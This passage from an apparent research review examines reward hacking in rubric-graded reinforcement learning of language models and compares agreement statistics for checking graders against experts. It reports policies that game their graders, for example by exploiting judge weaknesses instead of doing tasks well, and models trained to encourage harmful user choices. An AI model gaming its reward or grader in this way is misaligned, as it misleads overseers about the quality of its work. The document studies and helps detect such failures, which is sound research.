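The size of the measured loss depends heavily on the reference grader. It was 28 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 8 under Doubao-lite, from 78.0 to 69.8. Under a third grader, GPT-5.6-luna, the untrained policy scored 33.7 and a trained one 14.4. All three graders rated the answers worse on these criteria after training, but a claim such as "quality fell by half" would hold under only some of them. Part of the loss also reflects omissions in the training rubrics, which changing the grader would not fix.

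*MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same divergence for Qwen3-8B trained on HealthBench, with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the training grader. Training reward rose while the score from a panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined. The panel credited a criterion only if all three models passed it. Throughout training, the panel also found criteria that had earned credit even though the required content was entirely missing. However, the panel used a different grading prompt and graded answers to held-out prompts, so the training grader's errors may not account for the whole gap.

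### Cases where the grader kept up

The strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study is the most direct counterexample, because its runs used the same policy, prompts and panel as the runs that went wrong. Its reward closely tracked the panel's in both fields, and the exploitation rate stayed within about 5 points of its starting value. In these runs, a better grader was enough to keep disagreement with the panel from growing, though some remained at every checkpoint.

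A larger grader is not always necessary. *QUBRIC* trained the same policy with three graders: models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, and a proprietary frontier model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the resulting policies about equally, and all well above the starting point. *QUBRIC* attributes this to rubrics that even a mid-sized model can apply reliably. The comparison measures policy quality, not the graders' agreement at successive checkpoints, so all three graders could have lost some accuracy without changing the ranking.

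Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoided a fallible reference by working in mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. Their grader gives the probability that a final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze it. Next they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its training answers against the key, which they never gave the grader.

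The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the grader's scores were slightly too low and didn't become inflated as the policy changed. Its calibration error, the average distance between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional grader built on the same model. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained directly on the answer key.

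Calibration depended on problem difficulty. In a separate 50-step run on problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the grader's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that the grader marked correct stayed at 9 to 10% throughout the run, so the overconfidence apparently came from the harder problems and not from the policy learning to exploit the grader.

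This is good evidence that a grader can keep grading on-policy answers accurately, but the setting was far from rubric grading. Each answer had one checkable result, there was a single training run per reward, and the grader was the authors' own model. A run of 100 steps may also be too short to show a decline, since both rise-then-fall medical curves above peaked at step 200 or later. However, step counts from different set-ups are only roughly comparable.

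The last apparent exception comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9 for a whole answer. Some of these smaller graders scored answers immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers used them to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference grader score checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

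For every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader, the reference score rose and then fell. A larger grader delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the grader a rubric written by the reference model. With reasoning graders that had learned from the reference model's reasoning, the score kept rising. Agreement measured before policy training did not predict whether the score would fall. Krippendorff's alpha, shown here multiplied by 100, measures agreement beyond chance.

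| Grader | Agreement with the reference before training | Reference score during policy training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, taught without it | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, taught with the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

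The rising scores were misleading. The researchers read 100 answers from one of the successful policies and found that it consistently earned high scores by exploiting weaknesses of model graders instead of doing the task well. The training grader and the reference grader agreed throughout, but both overrated these answers. The reference grader continued to do so even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern. GPT-4.1 also overrated answers of this kind on a separate benchmark with a different format.

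### How well a reference grader can stand in for experts

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel on the same expert verdicts as the two training graders. The three panel models reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3, similar to the agreement that other studies report between human graders. The exploitation rate counts a criterion as failed only when all three models fail it, and this rule scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

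But the experts had judged older models' answers to other prompts, using other rubrics. The test shows that the panel can apply a rubric to ordinary answers about as well as people do, but not how accurate it is on checkpoint answers.

The strong training grader scored about 80 in both fields, just as well as the panel, so when it passes a criterion that the panel rejects, there is little reason to assume that experts would agree with the panel. The exploitation rates of 15% to 28% under the strong grader may therefore partly reflect the panel's mistakes. The evidence against the weak grader is firmer, since it scored 4 to 6 points below the panel in both fields.

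The exploitation rate is a lower bound on the panel's objections, because it leaves out criteria that only one or two of the three panel models reject. Mahmoud and colleagues also regard it as a conservative estimate of what experts would reject, but it may not be, because experts would pass some criteria that all three models fail, and the rate counts those against the grader.

The check on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has similar limits. On 29,511 HealthBench answer-criterion pairs, the model agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). The gap was widest on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). No physician judged the criteria on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-lite disagreed after training.

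#### What a constant error can and cannot produce

Yang and colleagues defend their reading by arguing that a constant bias in the reference grader can't make its score fall while quality rises. If the grader is always too harsh by the same amount, its score curve is lower but has the same shape.

By the formula in the previous section, if the reference grader's false pass rate and false fail rate stay constant and add up to less than 100%, its pass rate moves in the same direction as the experts' pass rate.

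The gap between two graders can widen even when their error rates stay constant. Suppose the training grader always agrees with experts, while the reference grader misses 40% of the criteria that experts pass but never passes one that experts fail. If the experts' pass rate rises from 30% to 60%, the training grader's score rises by the same amount, but the reference score rises only from 18% to 36%. The gap doubles from 12 to 24 points although the training grader made no mistakes. Strict references, such as panels that must agree unanimously, are prone to this effect. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence on its own, and a reference score that falls while the training grader's score rises is more telling.

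#### Errors that change with the answers

A reference grader can also make more errors as the answers change, even if its rule stays the same. Suppose it misses 10% of met criteria in short answers and 40% in long ones, and never passes an unmet criterion. If training makes answers longer and raises the experts' pass rate from 50% to 60%, the reference score drops from 45% to 36%. This would look like reward hacking even though the policy had improved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the reference grader's errors change with the policy.

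The worry is realistic, because training usually lengthens answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader, but they also grew to 2.8 times under the strong one, where the panel's scores kept pace with the training reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested length directly by halving the response limit. The answers were 42% shorter, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the physicians' criteria was 27.1, close to the 26.0 for the longer ones. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain these declines, though the reference graders could be reacting to some other feature that training made more common.

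#### Errors that both graders share

Errors shared by the training grader and the reference grader hide a decline. If both graders accept the same kind of bad answer, the policy can produce more of it while both scores rise and the graders' agreement stays high. Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning graders are a clear example. They were likely to share the reference model's errors because they had learned to imitate it.

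A panel of models from three companies should share fewer weaknesses with the training grader than a model that taught it. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members each matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, while all three scored only about 80 against experts. The two figures come from different answers and different statistics, but they suggest models often disagree with experts in the same places. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out failures shared by the panel and the training graders. The flat exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore mean that the grader stayed reliable, or that the policy found errors the panel also makes. Expert verdicts on the same checkpoint answers would show which explanation is right.

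## Studies in which people re-graded outputs from training

No published study appears to have tracked how well a rubric grader agrees with experts from one checkpoint to the next. Experts have judged rubric criteria, but often on answers from models other than the one being trained, as when Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel. A few teams have asked people to grade outputs from reinforcement learning, but their samples are small, none reports agreement for each checkpoint, and only one compared human grades with the full reward used in training.

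### Who graded what

Five studies come closest. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes medical models trained partly on rubric rewards, and *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that write slides and interactive web pages for lessons. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes chat models trained on a learned reward model that predicts human preferences without a rubric. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studies models that learn to give users harmful advice. The fifth is Wang, Hao and colleagues' study of planted biases. In the table, Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two raters rank the same answers, with a maximum of 1.

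| Study | Who graded | What they graded | Grader checked | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *HuatuoGPT-3* | One doctor | 200 single criteria, training step not stated | The training grader, and GPT-4.1 | Kappa 0.62 and 0.72 |
| *CogEvol* | Apparently one person | 128 pages from a weak model and a strong one | The training reward | Spearman 0.749 |
| Fu and colleagues | Two authors | 200 comparisons from all checkpoints | GPT-5-nano, used only for evaluation | Kappa 0.451 with each person, 0.527 between the two people |
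| Eshuijs and colleagues | Three authors | 150 responses, with later steps oversampled | GPT-4.1-mini, used only for evaluation | Alpha 0.786, against 0.807 for people |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Two authors | Outputs from 24 evaluation steps | The grader without the planted bias | Average error 0.095 |

Only *HuatuoGPT-3* clearly used an expert in the subject. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also had three ordinary users compare model outputs blind, but treat the result only as a sanity check.

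### A doctor's verdicts on rubric criteria

*HuatuoGPT-3* comes closest to re-validation. A doctor judged answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning on individual rubric criteria, and the paper compares those verdicts with the verdicts of the same 8-billion-parameter grader that supplied the reward. Agreement with the doctor was a kappa of 0.62 for that grader and 0.72 for GPT-4.1, which the team used for its benchmark scores.

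But the team reports no doctor's verdicts on answers from before training, so the kappa of 0.62 could be a fall, a rise, or no change. Zhou and colleagues' 0.58 can't serve as a baseline because they measured it for a different model, a 7-billion-parameter grader, on different answers. With a sample of 200, each kappa is also uncertain by about 0.1 either way. And with only one doctor, the team couldn't measure how often two doctors would have disagreed about the same criteria.

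The team also rescored the policy's HealthBench answers with three graders. Training raised the score by 22.2 points under the training grader, 21.3 under GPT-4.1 and 23.3 under GPT-5 Chat. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the training grader, the gain should have been larger under that grader than under the other two. All three graders are models, though, and this comparison would not reveal errors they share.

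### Human checks on evaluation graders

Fu and colleagues had two people and GPT-5-nano compare the policy's answers with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. GPT-5-nano agreed with each person on about 75% of comparisons, nearly as often as the two people agreed with each other (78%).

GPT-5-nano and the two people preferred the policy's answers at similar rates (68.5%, 70.0% and 71.5%, respectively). Yet GPT-5-nano disagreed with each person on a quarter of the individual comparisons. Similar overall rates don't prove that the verdicts match, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

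All 200 comparisons came from a run in which the policy's win rate rose steadily. In that run, Fu and colleagues passed the reward through a curve that flattens at high scores. Without this change, the same model's win rate began to fall after about 10,000 steps while its reward kept climbing. The human evaluation did not include outputs from this second run, where agreement was most likely to have changed.

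Eshuijs and colleagues sampled late output more heavily. They trained 11 models on a reward from a small Llama model that predicted a simulated user's satisfaction. Some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice, such as taking up smoking. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each response encouraged the harm or, for political questions, how closely it echoed the user's views. The three authors rated 150 responses on the same harm scale. Responses from after step 210 of 300 were three times as likely to be selected as earlier ones, so a little over half of the sample probably comes from the last 30% of training.

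GPT-4.1-mini matched the authors' ratings about as well as the authors matched one another's. The study is stronger than Mahmoud and colleagues' test of their panel in that people graded text that reinforcement learning had changed. But the task was easier, because the raters judged one fairly visible quality, whereas an expert with a rubric may have to check a dozen technical claims. Eshuijs and colleagues compared the Llama model that supplied the reward only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, not with the human ratings, and the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.572.

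In two of the three settings, GPT-4.1-mini gave lower harm scores than people did. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, its average score was 2.5 out of 5, while the average from Eshuijs and colleagues was 3.3. They argue that a constant offset cancels out, because their main measure is the difference between responses to users who want encouragement and responses to users who don't. That may be true, but only 8 of the 150 responses went to users who didn't want encouragement, which is too few to show that the offset is the same for both groups.

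Wang, Hao and colleagues had people check the score they used as a stand-in for true quality. Two authors graded outputs from 24 evaluation steps across several runs. Averaged over all the steps, their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095, compared with a planted bonus of 0.5. In a separate blind audit, five authors looked at outputs from around the step where exploitation began and judged whether the shortcut was visible. This audit tested when exploitation started, but not whether the grader's verdicts were right. Wang, Hao and colleagues consider dense human grading throughout training infeasible.

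### A human check on a full training reward

The reward in *CogEvol* combines a vision model's scores for screenshots of a page with an automated browser test of its buttons and controls. A human rater gave each of 128 pages a single mark from 0 to 5 without seeing the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward was 0.54 and the average human mark was 0.25.

That gap matters only if the grader overrated some pages more than others, because an equal excess on every page would cancel within each GRPO group. *CogEvol* reports one pair of averages for both models combined, so readers can't tell whether the grader overrated the stronger model's pages more than the weaker one's.

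Some of the disagreement between the reward and the human rater was deliberate. The reward gives zero to any page that fails the browser test, however good it looks. Of the 18 pages that failed, the human rater gave 13 some credit, and the average rating across all 18 was 0.32 out of 5. The developers accept this disagreement because partial credit would encourage the policy to produce pages that look complete but don't respond. An agreement statistic still counts these cases as grader errors.

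The developers had learned this from an earlier reward that judged only how pages looked. The policy trained on it produced educational games that had attractive opening screens but were often unplayable. For the same policy, the old reward showed a drop of 9.7 points on games and the new one a drop of 36. Testers then tried pages by hand and found 6 of 24 unusable in a build trained on the old reward, and 3 of 30 in the final model. The two rounds used different prompts, and a difference of this size could be chance. *CogEvol* also doesn't compare the testers' marks with the old reward page by page, which would have directly measured how well they agreed on output from a policy known to have exploited its grader.

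### Why pooled agreement can hide a decline

Suppose experts judge 100 criteria at step 0 and another 100 at step 600, and pass half each time. Suppose also that one grader gets worse between the two checkpoints and another is mediocre at both.

| | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Agreement | False pass rate | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declining grader, step 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
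| Declining grader, step 600 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Steady grader, step 0 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Steady grader, step 600 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Either grader, pooled | 40 | 10 | 75% | 40% | 0.50 |

The two graders have identical pooled counts, so any statistic calculated from those counts is the same for both. By step 600 the declining grader passes 70% of the criteria that experts fail, but its pooled agreement is still a respectable 75%.

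The pooled figure also depends on how many answers come from each checkpoint. With 150 criteria from step 0 and 50 from step 600, the declining grader's agreement would be 82.5%. Eshuijs and colleagues oversampled late steps, which brings the figure closer to the late value but still mixes early and late agreement.

Pooling can also make correlations and alpha higher than they would be in a typical part of the data, as Eshuijs and colleagues note about their own results. Their overall alpha for GPT-4.1-mini is 0.786, but the values in the three settings are 0.680, 0.640 and 0.844, which average 0.72. Some settings have more harmful responses than others, and detecting that broad difference raises a grader's overall alpha. GPT-4.1-mini trails the human raters by only 0.02 overall but by 0.16 in the setting where it did worst, although the values for individual settings are noisy because each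 has only 50 responses.

The same effect could account for much of the agreement in *CogEvol*, whose sample deliberately mixes weak and strong pages. If the reward and the rater both placed all 64 of the strong model's pages above all 64 of the weak model's, but their rankings within each model were unrelated, Spearman's correlation would be 0.75, almost exactly the reported 0.749. The real reward probably does better than this within each model, and the two models' pages probably overlap in the rankings. But GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt from the same policy, so telling a weak model from a strong one doesn't help training. The sample contains eight pages per prompt from each model, the same number as in a training group. A correlation calculated within each set of eight would have been more informative.

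Another reason to expect 0.749 to be slightly too high is that the developers used agreement with human ratings to choose among versions of the grading prompt. A score used to choose a prompt tends to overstate how well that prompt will do on new pages.

### Earlier evidence from learned reward models

People graded policies at different stages of optimisation before rubric rewards existed. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then trained several policies against it, varying how far each could move from its starting point to raise its score. People compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by humans.

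A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the heaviest optimisation, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured the same rise and fall using a model in place of human judges.

Stiennon and colleagues showed that a reward can stop matching human judgment, and that splitting the human verdicts by amount of optimisation reveals the mismatch. Their result doesn't establish how quickly rubric graders' agreement with people declines, because their reward model was a learned scorer that was small by today's standards, the policies came from separate runs, and people stated an overall preference instead of judging criteria.

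Bai and colleagues examined the problem on chat models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores stayed close at first, but as the reward rose, the second model gave lower scores than the first. They concluded that reward models become less reliable at high scores. This is indirect evidence about how people would grade the answers, because the second set of scores came from a model. To address the problem, Bai and colleagues collected new human comparisons of answers from the latest policies and retrained the reward models and policies about once a week.

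### What a direct study would report

A direct study could borrow its design from Yang and colleagues, who compared two graders every 20 steps, but with experts in place of the reference grader. For each checkpoint, it would report:

- how many answers and criteria the experts judged, and what qualified them to do so
- the experts' pass rate beside the grader's
- the false pass rate and the false fail rate, each with a margin of error
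- how often two experts disagreed about the same criterion
- the proxy reward at that step.

The list should include disagreement between experts because trained answers may be harder for everyone to judge. If experts also disagree more with one another at step 600, their lower agreement with the grader does not necessarily mean that the grader has become less accurate.

Studies need to report pass rates and grader error rates together because a policy can improve while its grader becomes less accurate. Suppose doctors pass 40% of criteria at step 0 and 52% at step 400, while the grader's false pass rate rises from 18% to 45% and its false fail rate stays at 5%. The grader's pass rate then rises from 49% to 71%, a gain of 22 points, although the policy improved by only 12.

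Eshuijs and colleagues could take a rough first look with existing data by splitting their 150 ratings at step 210, which would give roughly 66 early responses and 84 late ones. Those samples are large enough to show a collapse in agreement but not a modest decline, and they would test only the evaluation grader. To test the graders that supply rubric rewards, someone would first have to collect expert verdicts.

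## Choosing an agreement statistic when the pass rate changes

If rubric training works, experts mark more criteria as met at each successive checkpoint. Most agreement statistics change with this pass rate, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. Some even improve while the grader gets worse. To judge a grader over a whole run, developers need statistics that separate changes in the grader's errors from changes in the policy's answers.

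### The two-by-two table

All the usual statistics come from four counts. In this illustration, experts and a grader judge the same 1,000 criteria.

| | Experts: met | Experts: not met | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: met | $a$ = 270 | $b$ = 140 | 410 |
| Grader: not met | $c$ = 30 | $d$ = 560 | 590 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 140 are wrong passes and the 30 are wrong fails. If a criterion describes a fault, "met" and "not met" have to be swapped before counting so that the top row always means the answer earned credit. Mahmoud and colleagues made this swap when they analysed HealthBench's negative criteria.

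| Statistic | Formula | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | $(a+d)/n$ | 0.83 |
| False pass rate, $f$ | $b/(b+d)$ | 0.20 |
| False fail rate, $m$ | $c/(a+c)$ | 0.10 |
| Youden's J | $1-f-m$ | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | $1-(f+m)/2$ | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 | average of $2a/(2a+b+c)$ and $2d/(2d+b+c)$ | 0.81 |

Medical statisticians call $1-m$ sensitivity and $1-f$ specificity. Balanced accuracy is their average, and J is balanced accuracy on a different scale. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the experts'.

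In kappa, $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the experts and the grader kept their own pass rates but ignored the answers. Here experts pass 30% and the grader passes 41%, so $p_e$ is 0.30 × 0.41 + 0.70 × 0.59, or 0.536. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but replaces $p_e$ with $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two pass rates. The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of verdicts. In this table, AC1 is 0.69 and the Matthews coefficient is 0.65.

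Published error rates don't always use these denominators. Mahmoud and colleagues list a "false-positive rate" of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini on medical criteria, but this rate, the false-negative rate and the agreement rate add up to 100%, so it is a share of all criteria. The false pass rate, as a share of the criteria their panel failed, would be 15% if the panel passed 30% of all criteria and 52% if it passed 80%.

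### An unchanged grader with a rising pass rate

Now suppose the grader keeps a false pass rate of 20% and a false fail rate of 10% for the whole run, while the policy improves.

| Expert pass rate | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.895 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
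| Matthews coefficient | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw agreement rises because this grader correctly judges 90% of met criteria and 80% of unmet ones, and met criteria become more common. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster. At a pass rate of 95%, two raters who ignored the answers would agree 83% of the time, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

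Many papers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's verbal labels. On that scale, this grader would drop from "substantial" to "fair" agreement without making any new kind of mistake. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary.

Kappa can also rise when training lifts the pass rate from a low level towards the middle, because it is highest when passes and fails are fairly even. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from about 0.25 to 0.38. If those were expert pass rates, the unchanged grader's kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.67.

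### A worse grader with higher agreement

In the next table, the policy again improves until experts pass 90% of criteria. In the last column, the grader itself also gets worse, and its false pass rate rises from 20% to 50%.

| | Start | Later, same grader | Later, worse grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert pass rate | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| False pass rate | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| False fail rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
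| Raw agreement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Wrong passes per 1,000 criteria | 140 | 20 | 50 |

A developer who watched raw agreement or AC1 would conclude that the grader had improved. Kappa falls to 0.34, but this is hard to distinguish from the 0.39 that an unchanged grader reaches at a pass rate of 95%. Kappa can also stay the same when the grader gets worse. It is 0.40 both at a pass rate of 10% with the original error rates and at a pass rate of 50% with a false pass rate of 50%.

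The number of wrong passes also falls, from 140 to 50, but only because the outputs now fail fewer criteria. The average reward is therefore less inflated than at the start. However, the grader now catches only half of the remaining failures, which are what the policy still has to learn from.

### The dispute over kappa

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should choose model graders by balanced accuracy or J rather than by kappa, F1 or raw agreement. Its main argument rests on the formula given earlier, in which the difference a grader measures between two models is J times the real difference in quality. A grader with a higher J therefore preserves more of the real difference.

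One of their cases has 1,000 answers, 83 of which break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of the 83 and wrongly flags 133 acceptable answers. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has better raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68). B also has a higher kappa, calculated from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A would probably be safer as a source of reward, because it misses 24% of the rule-breaking answers, compared with 43% for B.

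Another simulation covered 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five models in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. The simulation didn't include kappa. It also drew error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes half of the simulated judges worse than chance. Real candidates are rarely that bad, so the margins may not be the same for them.

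Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, made the opposite choice, apparently for the same reason. They chose kappa over F1 because they expected the model graders to answer "no" much more often than "yes", and kappa handles that imbalance better. Two people without clinical training judged 64 chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis against seven safety criteria, giving 448 verdicts. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and the best model grader reached 0.75 against their consensus.

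Their argument is sound but limited. Where experts pass 95% of criteria, a grader that passes everything has a raw agreement of 0.95 and an F1 for passes of 0.97, but a kappa of 0. J is also 0, so this is a reason to avoid F1 but not to prefer kappa to J. Reese and colleagues also compared graders on one fixed set of responses, so the pass rate was the same for every grader. Re-validation compares one grader on sets with different pass rates, which is a problem for kappa because its chance correction depends on the pass rate.

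Collot and colleagues' other objection to kappa is weaker here. They say that correcting for chance makes no sense when the truth is known, and that kappa measures consistency between raters instead of accuracy. But experts' verdicts on rubric criteria aren't the known truth, and experts disagree with one another.

#### What the older literature found

These problems are already known in medical statistics. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) discussed how strongly kappa depends on true prevalence. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa, one of which is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives two examples in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 cases. Kappa is 0.63 when they see the disease progressing in 37% of cases, and lower when they see it in 80%.

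*A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the other paradox, which is that at the same raw agreement, kappa is lower for raters who say "yes" equally often than for raters with different rates. Suppose experts pass 30 of 100 criteria and two graders each make 20 errors. A balanced grader makes 10 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails, and its kappa is 0.52. A lenient grader makes 20 wrong passes, and its kappa is 0.60. J is also higher for the lenient grader, at 0.71 compared with 0.52. Neither statistic can replace the false pass rate, because both are higher for the grader that wrongly passes twice as many criteria.

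AC1 was designed to avoid the low-kappa problem. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend it for all cases. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, including whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 0.84, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88, and Zec and colleagues regard the kappa as misleading.

But one evaluator classed no trial as community-randomised, while the other two classed four and six that way, so the three never agreed on a community trial. For anyone who needs to find the rare cases, a kappa near zero is the better description. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also reports that AC1 stays close to raw agreement even when all the agreement is on one category. Late in training, the rare cases are the criteria that the policy still fails, and a grader that missed every one could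 still have a high AC1. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that the two coefficients compare raw agreement with quite different things, so a study can't switch from kappa to AC1 midway and treat the values as one series.

### When the error rates change without a change in the grader

J and balanced accuracy are independent of the pass rate only if the two error rates are also independent of it. Collot and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they assume a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model it compares. Successive checkpoints are in effect different models, and training can break this assumption in at least three ways.

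The false pass rate can change because the mix of answers changes, even if the grader scores each kind of answer the same way. In the earlier example of hollow answers, it rose from 15% to 51% for this reason.

The false pass rate can also rise because policies probably learn the easy criteria first, leaving failures that are harder to grade. Suppose 700 criteria fail at the start, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of the 400 clear failures and 40% of the 300 borderline ones, or 20% overall. If only 20 clear and 80 borderline failures remain later, the overall rate rises to 33%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged. Difficulty can affect error rates this much in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Developers can see how much of a rise comes from the remaining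 failures being harder by recalculating the false pass rate using only criteria that experts marked as failed at both checkpoints.

The experts' own mistakes are the third and least obvious way. For example, the grader could be faultless while each expert gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong.

| True pass rate | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faultless grader's apparent false pass rate | 5% | 10% | 50% |
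| Second expert's apparent false pass rate against the first | 14% | 18% | 50% |

At a true pass rate of 90%, an expert judging 1,000 criteria wrongly fails 90 of the 900 that are met and correctly fails 90 of the 100 that are not. Half of the expert's 180 fails are therefore mistakes, and the faultless grader passes all of those criteria. So the false pass rate can rise during a successful run because of expert errors alone. Comparing a second expert's verdicts on the same criteria with the first's reveals the problem, because the second expert's apparent false pass rate rises too. Real experts' errors cluster on borderline criteria, so the effect won't match this table exactly, but a high pass rate will tend to produce it.

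### Why wrong passes on rewarded criteria matter most

J has a direct connection to training that kappa lacks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a reward that is simply right or wrong. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Right answers therefore spread when J is positive and die out when it is negative. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python behaved this way when they added errors to the reward. They note that the error rates may drift during training, in which case the formula gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

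But equal values of J don't guarantee equal results. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments, a J of 0.3 led to a final score of 16.0 when most errors were wrong fails and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. The 1.4-point gap is small, but those errors were random. The gap should be larger for errors that a policy can learn to trigger, because a wrong pass rewards the policy for triggering the error again, while a wrong fail usually just slows learning.

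Because some criteria are worth more than others, developers should also weight the false pass rate by points. In the bicarbonate example, the expert marked two criteria as failed, one worth 4 points and one worth 2, and the grader wrongly passed the 4-point criterion. The false pass rate is 50% unweighted and 67% weighted by points. The weighted rate differs from the exploitation rate, whose denominator is newly earned credit rather than the criteria that the answer fails.

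### How much the figures can vary by chance

A thousand verdicts contain less information than a thousand independent ones would, because verdicts on the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a grader that accepts "for safety" as an explanation may wrongly pass the answer on three criteria at once. If each answer receives $k$ verdicts with correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is the number of verdicts divided by $1+(k-1)\rho$. With 11.5 criteria per rubric, as in Zhou and colleagues' data, a correlation of only 0.1 makes 1,000 verdicts equivalent to about 490 independent ones.

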